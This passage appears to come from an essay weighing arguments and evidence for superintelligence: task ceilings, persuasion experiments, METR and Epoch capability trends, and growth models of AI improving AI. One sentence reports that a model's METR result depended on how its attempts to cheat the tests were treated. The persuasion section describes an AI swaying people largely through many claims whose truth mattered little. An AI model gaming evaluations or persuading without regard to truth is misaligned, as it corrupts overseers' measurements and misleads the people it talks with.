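Yudkowsky's reply to the theorem uses coin tosses. Suppose that several predictors watch a coin of unknown bias. One of them always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal if that happens to be the right figure and useless otherwise. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next toss a probability of

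$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

of landing heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails that is about two thirds. Within a few hundred tosses this predictor does nearly as well as the first on a 73% coin, and it also copes with a 7% coin. A person can do something that Laplace's rule can't, which is to notice that the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. An ideal predictor that considered every possible program would find patterns that no person could see.

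Each of these predictors succeeds in a wider range of worlds than the one before. None of them would help in a world where every sequence of tosses is equally likely, because even a thousand heads in a row would not make the next toss any easier to predict. The theorem averages over worlds like that, and we don't live in one. Yudkowsky also answers the point about octopuses by arguing that people are specialized, but for something so broad that it allowed them to walk on the Moon.

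As for civilization, he cites the self-taught Go program AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to surpass everything generations of masters had discovered. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Go has exact rules that let a computer play itself millions of times and score every game correctly, and nobody can simulate a marriage or a central bank that way.

Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, but his coin example doesn't answer Kelly's point about animals. It shows that some minds are more general than others, but not that every pair of minds can be ranked.

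### One scale or many tasks

A system that surpassed the best humans at virtually every cognitive task would be superintelligent whether or not intelligence is a single quantity, and whatever weights Legg and Hutter chose. Similarly, a decathlon needs a points table because different athletes win different events, but if one athlete won all ten, nobody would need the table to know who was best. Kelly is probably right, as are Riemer and Peter, that minds can't all be ranked on a single scale, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't require such a ranking.

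Their objection does count against some arguments *for* superintelligence, such as Wang's inference from the Riemann hypothesis to every other field.

Kelly also makes the empirical claim that no single entity will do everything better than humans. He argues that engineers can't optimize every dimension at once, so a machine that does everything will do each task worse than a specialized machine. That seems true, but a superintelligence has to outperform humans rather than specialized machines, and human abilities also reflect trade-offs. A phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera but still does arithmetic faster than any accountant. Kelly observes that machines as a class outperform the human body at running, lifting and precise cutting, although no single machine outperforms it at all three. If groups of systems count, as they do on many definitions, a large enough collection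 of specialized systems could be a superintelligence, provided that something could assign each job to the right one.

### Where the ceilings are

If what matters is superiority task by task, then the room above humans also has to be judged task by task. Chess is the easiest case because it has a standard measure of skill, the Elo rating. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A player whose rating is $D$ points higher than the opponent's has an expected score per game of

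$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

The best human players have ratings of around 2,850, and the strongest chess programs are listed at roughly 3,650. A gap of 800 points gives the program an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-2})$, or about 0.99 per game, so the human would expect about one point from a hundred games, perhaps from two draws. If the program gained another 400 points, it would be much better at chess, but its expected score would rise only to 0.999, a change that a human opponent would hardly notice.

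The 800 points are not a real measurement, though, because human ratings come from games between humans and program ratings come from games between programs. The formula uses only differences, so adding 200 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs. Measuring the gap would require a large number of games between humans and programs. Nobody doubts that the programs win, but we can't tell from these lists exactly how much stronger they are.

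Most work is less orderly than chess. Sotala reviews research on human expertise, including work by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed chess masters, weather forecasters, test pilots and accountants as experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, court judges, stock brokers and intelligence analysts as experts who perform badly. Much of the difference comes from feedback. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right, while an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of question each time and never learn the answer.

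The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein add that expertise requires stable links between what an expert can observe and what happens next. These links are fairly stable in medicine and firefighting, but practically absent for the prices of individual stocks and long-term political events. They ask how anyone could have predicted the twentieth century, given that Hitler, Stalin and Mao might each have been born a girl.

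Experts can do badly because there are no regularities to learn, in which case a superintelligence would do no better than we do. They can also do badly because they get too little feedback to learn the regularities that exist. A machine that could study millions of past cases might then do far better than any expert.

It is hard to know in advance which reason applies. In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible. But in a later tournament with shorter-term questions, Tetlock's superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, so the analysts had not reached the highest accuracy possible on those questions.

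Sotala gives the superforecasters' results as Brier scores, on which 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5. They scored 0.25 in their first year, against 0.37 for the other participants, and 0.07 by the end of the second. Someone who always gave 65% to the outcome that happened would score about 0.25, and someone who always gave it 81% would score about 0.07. If the later score is typical, even a perfect forecaster could improve on the superforecasters by only 0.07 on such questions. It may not be typical, because the questions changed from year to year and some sets may have been easier. There may be more room for improvement in how far ahead forecasts can reach. Superforecasters were as accurate 300 days before an event as the others were at 100, and a machine might match that accuracy even earlier.

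### Persuasion and forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real-world tasks are like chess, because chance limits performance at many tasks and humans are already near the limit. They make two testable predictions, which are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

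*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence about persuasion from four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers paid the human experts well, offered prizes of up to £1,000, and let the debaters choose the issues. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

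| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. But it had been writing 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

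The AI's advantage looks like Bostrom's speed form of superintelligence, with little sign of superior quality. The fast AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12, and across all the conditions the number of claims closely tracked the size of the effect. Whether the claims were true made little difference.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had disappeared for both.

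These results refute the idea that trained humans are near the ceiling of persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers. They are a weaker test of what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's interests, and giving away 21 pence barely is. The experiments also prevented the humans from pasting in prepared text, which is the sort of simple tool the prediction allows. The results are easier to trust than a company's claims about its own product. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, paid for the work, and anyone can recompute the results from the published data, though the institute does not release most of the transcripts.

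There is less evidence on forecasting. In 2026 an AI system won one of the seasonal cups run by Metaculus, a public forecasting site. That makes it hard to maintain that AI forecasters are clearly worse than good human ones. But first place in one tournament depends partly on luck, and a rank doesn't show the size of the margin. If humans are close to the limit, the best forecasters will have similar scores, and a machine that has caught up with them should win sometimes. The evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be stronger if AI systems kept winning, or if they beat the best human teams by a wide margin on questions about elections and wars.

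## Extrapolating measured progress

In many fields it is possible to outperform the best humans, and one argument for superintelligence is that AI systems are improving fast enough to do so. Companies have spent more and more on computing power, researchers have found better algorithms, and measured performance has risen at a fairly steady rate. If the spending and research continue, performance should pass the human level and keep rising. Unlike the argument from the brain, this one can be used to estimate when this would happen, but it depends on the extra assumption that the next few years will resemble the last few.

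### Scaling laws

The belief that AI progress is predictable owes a lot to scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the resources that go into training it. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how bad its predictions are. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls with training compute $C$ roughly as

$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.05},$$

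as long as the model and its training data grow in step. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, because $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by another 11%. The pattern held over a range of more than a millionfold, so a company could estimate how well a huge model would predict text before paying to train it.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count scaling laws among the few inputs to AI forecasts that have real predictive value. (Language models drafted most of that RAND report, under human direction.) But the laws predict loss, and nobody has a formula for converting loss into the ability to do a task such as running a drug trial.

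Recent gains also came from changes in training methods. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that during 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%, largely without larger training runs. Companies had started to use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting "reasoning models" work through a problem at length before answering. Forecasters can't use a law about predicting text to estimate how far this will go, so they now mostly extrapolate measured ability directly.

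### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then has a model attempt each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and fits a curve to the results. As a formula, the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$ is

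$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, and models usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one two-hour task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

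Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled seven and a half times in those 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. METR originally estimated seven months per doubling, and its more recent data suggest about four. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

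The latest figures are much less certain than the older ones. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval was this wide partly because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had to guess how long people would need for some of them. Defects in the tests add further uncertainty. METR (2026) found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

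METR's chart has influenced much investment. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies compete over their scores and give METR free computing credits, but no money. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so readers who suspect that the credits have biased the trend can refit it themselves.

In November 2026, METR updated its measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

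### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark, or standard test, is a poor instrument for following progress over many years, because old models score near zero on it and new ones soon score near 100%. The research group Epoch AI gets around this by joining many benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a scale built from nearly 40 of them. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $a_b$, and the model's expected score is

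$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

This is close to the Elo formula for chess, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still get comparable numbers if other models and benchmarks link them. As with chess ratings, only the differences between numbers are meaningful. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

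GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale. The highest score Epoch AI listed in early September 2026 was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166. The record had risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI keeps its own version of the index, and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives that index's rate of increase as 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

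The two measures roughly agree. As a rule of thumb, a five-point gain on the index corresponds to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success, so 14 points a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. The measures differ somewhat on past acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, and an acceleration of only 40% in METR's series to October 2024.

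### When a model could do a month's work

Suppose that someone wants to know when AI will reach a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours, the number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4.$$

That takes about 14 months if the doubling time is four months, and about 24 months if it is seven. Counting from spring 2026, that means mid-2027 or spring 2028.

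But METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the starting value could be very different. Requiring the model to succeed 80% of the time also lowers the starting value, to about 4 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 17 months | 30 months |
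| 4 hours (80% success) | 5.4 | 22 months | 38 months |

At the 50% level, then, the date falls between autumn 2026, which has already passed, and autumn 2028. Exponential growth limits this wide range, because even a sixfold error in the starting value shifts the date by less than three doubling times. The pace matters more the further ahead one looks. A working year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings from 16 hours, which takes 28 months at the faster pace and 49 at the slower.

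All of this assumes that the curve stays exponential. METR tried straight-line and hyperbolic curves on its data up to March 2025, and both fit much worse than an exponential. It also considered an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off. Since growth showed no sign of slowing, the data could not be used to estimate where such a curve would bend, and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

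### From a month of work to superintelligence

Extending these trend lines to 2035 cannot show whether AI will be superintelligent by then, because neither scale defines a level that counts as superintelligence.

METR measures tasks by the working time of people who completed them, so a task that no human can do has no length. Even a system that completes half of all career-long projects, at about 80,000 hours each, might work faster than one competent person but no better. Reaching that length would take a little over 12 doublings from 16 hours, or roughly four years at the faster pace. The Epoch index has a similar problem. If the trend continued, a model would score around 176 in mid-2027, but nobody knows what a system with that score could do outside the tests.

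Breadth is a bigger difficulty, because superintelligence has to exceed the best people at virtually everything. The date therefore depends on the areas where AI is weakest. METR found similar growth in other domains but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A domain where the horizon is a thousandth as long as in software is about ten doublings behind. If its horizon also doubled every four months, it would take more than three years to reach software's current level.

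Tests also differ from jobs, even in software. METR says its two-hour tasks are what a new hire who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that the tasks are unrealistic in other ways too: a computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes.

Data from real work partly support the complaint. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of the company's own research tasks that AI agents completed alone. From March to October 2026, it rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling every five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working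 month about 31 months later, in spring 2029 rather than mid-2027. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and OpenAI's staff may have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. He puts the horizon at 80% success at about 9 minutes inside Google and, after adjusting for badly specified tasks, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. Part of the gap between these horizons and METR's is a difference in units, because someone who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. At ten times the speed, two hours of an OpenAI researcher's time would be about 20 hours on METR's scale. But units can't explain the whole gap, which by Naam's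 count is more than thirtyfold at 80% success.

### Whether current methods will stall

Yann LeCun thinks that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Trends in coding scores can't refute him, because models could keep improving at code without ever learning to deal with the physical world as a teenager does. The best reply is that the trends don't depend on one method. Reasoning models more than doubled the growth of Epoch's index, and if language models stall, researchers may find something else. People who claim that superintelligence is coming can reasonably hope for this, but if they rely on it, they give up the claim that known methods are enough.

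Gary Marcus criticizes the measure in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that 50% is a low bar, that the chart covers only software, and that much of the recent progress probably came from tools such as code interpreters and verification rather than from larger models. The last point matters little for feasibility, because a superintelligent system could also use tools, but it weakens the case for spending another trillion dollars on larger models.

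His point about reliability is more serious, and its effect can be roughly estimated. Horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80% correspond to $\beta = 1$ in METR's formula. If the same curve held at 99%, the horizon there would be about 10 minutes, between six and seven doublings below the 50% figure. Requiring 99% reliability would therefore delay any milestone by a little over two years at the faster pace, or nearly four at the slower. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, but it can't measure the 99% horizon without many more short tasks. Naam's figures are a reason to doubt that the rates are the same in real work.

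The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the same data, gives a possible reason. Companies began with little reinforcement learning, so they could expand it very quickly. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, but once the share reaches half, it can at most double. The post therefore forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, though its median estimate for the time to AGI is still three years.

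A slowdown of that size would delay distant milestones much more than near ones. If the doubling time went from four months to seven in January 2027, a one-month horizon would arrive three or four months later than on the faster trend. A one-year horizon would arrive more than a year later, and superintelligence presumably lies further out than that.

Chips, power and data could also run short. If a training run cost $10 billion and the price tripled every year, a run would cost $810 billion after four years, which hardly anyone could pay. The supply of human-written text is limited, and reinforcement learning replaces it best where a computer can check the answers. Better software helps by reducing the compute needed. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. But researchers need compute to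 find those improvements, so a shortage of chips would probably slow software progress as well as the growth of training runs.

METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would greatly slow progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. Outsiders can't check that conclusion, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

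Results from 2026 have contradicted some sceptical claims about current methods. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system learns to act in unfamiliar puzzle environments, count against the claim that models can only handle problems like those in their training data. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a neutral harness (the software that manages a model's memory and tools) and 99.9% with one that suited it better. Epoch's index kept climbing through the first half of 2026 at about the same rate as before, contrary to the claim that progress would stop once larger training runs stopped producing gains. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, had already noted that many claims about what AI can't do quickly turned out to be false.

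Other claims still stand. ARC-AGI-3 is a closed world with fixed rules, and its organisers do not treat a high score as proof of AGI. Nobody has shown that a model can complete long tasks with 99% reliability or build up skill on the job as a person does. Models' judgement also remains weak on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, its staff found none of the designs useful.

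## Models of AI improving AI

METR's and Epoch's trend lines come mostly from years in which people did nearly all AI research. If AI systems take over that research, progress could speed up, and anyone who extends the old trends will expect superintelligence too late. In the extreme case, each improvement would bring the next one sooner, and AI would go from human level to superintelligence in a few years or even months. Good's 1965 argument for this intelligence explosion was purely verbal. Economists have since turned it into equations, and AI companies have started to publish some of the numbers needed to apply them.

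### The premise that does the work

Good held that once a machine could design better machines than people can, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. This doesn't follow, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount, and progress could stall not far above the human level.

Chalmers divides the argument into steps. First, people will build AI at about the human level. They will then extend it into what he calls AI+, which is more intelligent than any person. Finally, AI+ will lead to AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI+ is better than people at designing AI, so it can design a system more intelligent than itself, which can do the same, and so on until the result is AI++.

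The repetition reaches AI++ only if the gains don't shrink too fast. Chalmers therefore relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the one before, capability grows a thousandfold after 73 generations. But if each gain is only nine tenths as large as the last (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), capability levels off at about 2.7 times its starting value.

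Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He says a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person let Turing design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Both objections seem right, and one anecdote can't support a claim about dozens of generations of machines.

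Even if the thesis is true, the process could be slow. If each generation takes six months, 73 generations take 36.5 years.

### The standard growth model

The usual model replaces intelligence with something easier to measure. Let $S$ be the level of AI software, for example the number of AI researchers of a given quality that a company can run on its existing chips. Let $E$ be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. In suitable units, the model assumes that

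$$S = E^r.$$

The exponent $r$ is the return to research effort. If $r = 2$, then doubling the total effort doubles the software level twice.

While people do the research, progress depends on how many of them companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, the effort per month is proportional to $S$, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Each doubling of $S$ then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last one, but a workforce twice as large does the work. So the time per doubling changes by a factor of

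$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}.$$

If $r = 1$, this factor is 1 and the software grows exponentially. If $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and if $r = 0.8$, it takes about 19% more. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and gradually slows if $r$ is below 1, even though AI is doing all the work.

The table's assumed time for the first doubling, 4.5 months, comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

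| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | Never |
| 1.0 | The same | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 37 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 23 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 14 months |

At $r = 1.2$ the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 41 months. This is impossible in reality, and the model produces this result only because it is highly idealised. It keeps $r$ constant, although $r$ must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the best that the chips allow. It assumes that AI can do every part of the research, that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and that experiments need no extra chips. It also treats better AI as equivalent to more AI. A million mediocre physicists may not be able to replace one Einstein, so this might understate the effect of better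 AI.

The table also leaves out a jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens, or pieces of text, per day, and that a model uses about $5 \times 10^5$ tokens to do a researcher's day of work. The chips could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier labs employ, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models do, which may be optimistic. But if the estimate is even roughly right, automation could produce a burst of progress even with $r$ below 1, which would then fade, possibly after AI had passed the human level.

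### Estimates of the return to research

To estimate $r$, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubled twice while the number of researchers doubled once, $r$ is about 2. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison for several areas of computer science in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which implies $r$ is above 1.

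*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, so the data for the first two fields are compatible with progress that fizzles out.

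The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which leaves out, for example, a chip engineer whose work made the experiments possible. More seriously, the estimates come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, and some software improvements are much more useful at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains only when there is a lot of training compute. During an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, researchers would find fewer improvements of this kind, so $r$ would be lower than in the past. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which biases them downwards.

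Chan and colleagues nevertheless average Ho and Whitfill's figures and calculate that, after full automation, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Their model has an extra parameter, $\lambda$, for the effect of having more researchers working at once. Doubling the workforce multiplies the pace by $2^\lambda$, and the averaged data give $\lambda = 1.40$, so twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, and they warn in the same paper that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. With the same $r$ but $\lambda = 1$, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it takes about 44. An explosion would still happen in this model, but its speed depends on $\lambda$ as well as $r$.

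The agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small group of people wrote them. Eth and Davidson co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which uses values from Ho and Whitfill. Davidson also wrote *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* with Tom Houlden, and they acknowledge that "guesswork and subjective judgement" strongly influence their results.

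### Whether experiments would run short

A research idea usually needs testing, and testing needs chips. If a company had a million times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If $\sigma$ is above 1, more thought can make up for fewer experiments, for instance because researchers choose them better, and an explosion needs only $r > 1$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the supply of experiments caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that even a fixed number of human researchers would produce one, and hardly anyone believes this happens.

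Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. They got $\sigma = 2.58$, which means that compute and researchers are good substitutes. But as models grow, an informative experiment may have to grow too, so they made a second estimate, replacing the amount of research compute with the number of experiments that a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model. This gave $\sigma = -0.10$. A negative $\sigma$ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

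So the same data support opposite conclusions, and there are only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company and year, and they warn that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Even the 2024 figure is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch's Josh You that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and experiments 90%.

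The main disagreement is whether researchers can learn what works in large models from tests on small ones. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs. But if a company also uses those algorithms to train a larger model, it can run only as many experiments at the new frontier size as it could at the old one. Chan and colleagues consider it plausible that researchers could get better at extrapolating from small experiments, as they already do with scaling laws. If AI systems learned to predict the result of a huge training run from a run a thousandth the size, and later from one a millionth the size, researchers could run more useful experiments without any new chips, but nobody has shown that AI systems can make such predictions.

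Training also takes time. A frontier run can last three months or more, and Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that models of an intelligence explosion have neglected this delay. If every generation takes at least three months, there can be at most four generations a year, and capability can't become infinite at a finite date. It could still grow faster than exponentially if each generation were a bigger improvement than the last. Companies can avoid some of the delay by improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again, though it is unclear how much they can improve it this way.

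The number of chips need not stay fixed, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the two are about equal, the world's research effort would grow much faster, whatever the value of $r$. But this route is slower than a software explosion because it requires new factories and power stations. It also depends on continued investment.

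### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that accelerating growth would continue for long enough afterwards, and he gives five reasons.

Thorstad first argues that long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so a claim that one is coming needs very good evidence. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the world's population that became infinite in 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good reason to distrust any curve that reaches infinity. But Thorstad is arguing against the prospect of a machine orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and superintelligence may need much less growth than that. If AI progressed at ten times its present pace for two years and then almost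 stopped, Thorstad would be right that there was no singularity, but AI would still have made 20 years of progress in two.

Another reason is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad is right that AI software will follow the same pattern, but the growth model already allows for this, and an explosion requires only that productivity not fall too fast. His semiconductor example suggests a high return. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors per chip every two years, or more than 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an $r$ of about 5. The effort included spending on equipment as well as people, so the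 return to researchers alone was lower, and AI software may have lower returns than semiconductors.

Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is stronger. If nine tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the other tenth doesn't change, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow tenth might be deciding which problems are worth working on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) partly answers this by separating two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the tasks that AI can already do, and greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share falls from a tenth to a fiftieth, the maximum speedup rises from tenfold to fiftyfold. So an explosion is possible in principle if automation spreads fast enough, but nobody has data on which tasks will be automated last.

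Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, circuits overheat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. These limits matter most for an explosion that depends on better hardware. An explosion driven only by better software would avoid them at first, but software has limits too. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, no amount of intelligence can more than double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may improve much further. The result could be a period of rapid growth that ends when the improvable parts are nearly perfect and the rest account for almost all the cost.

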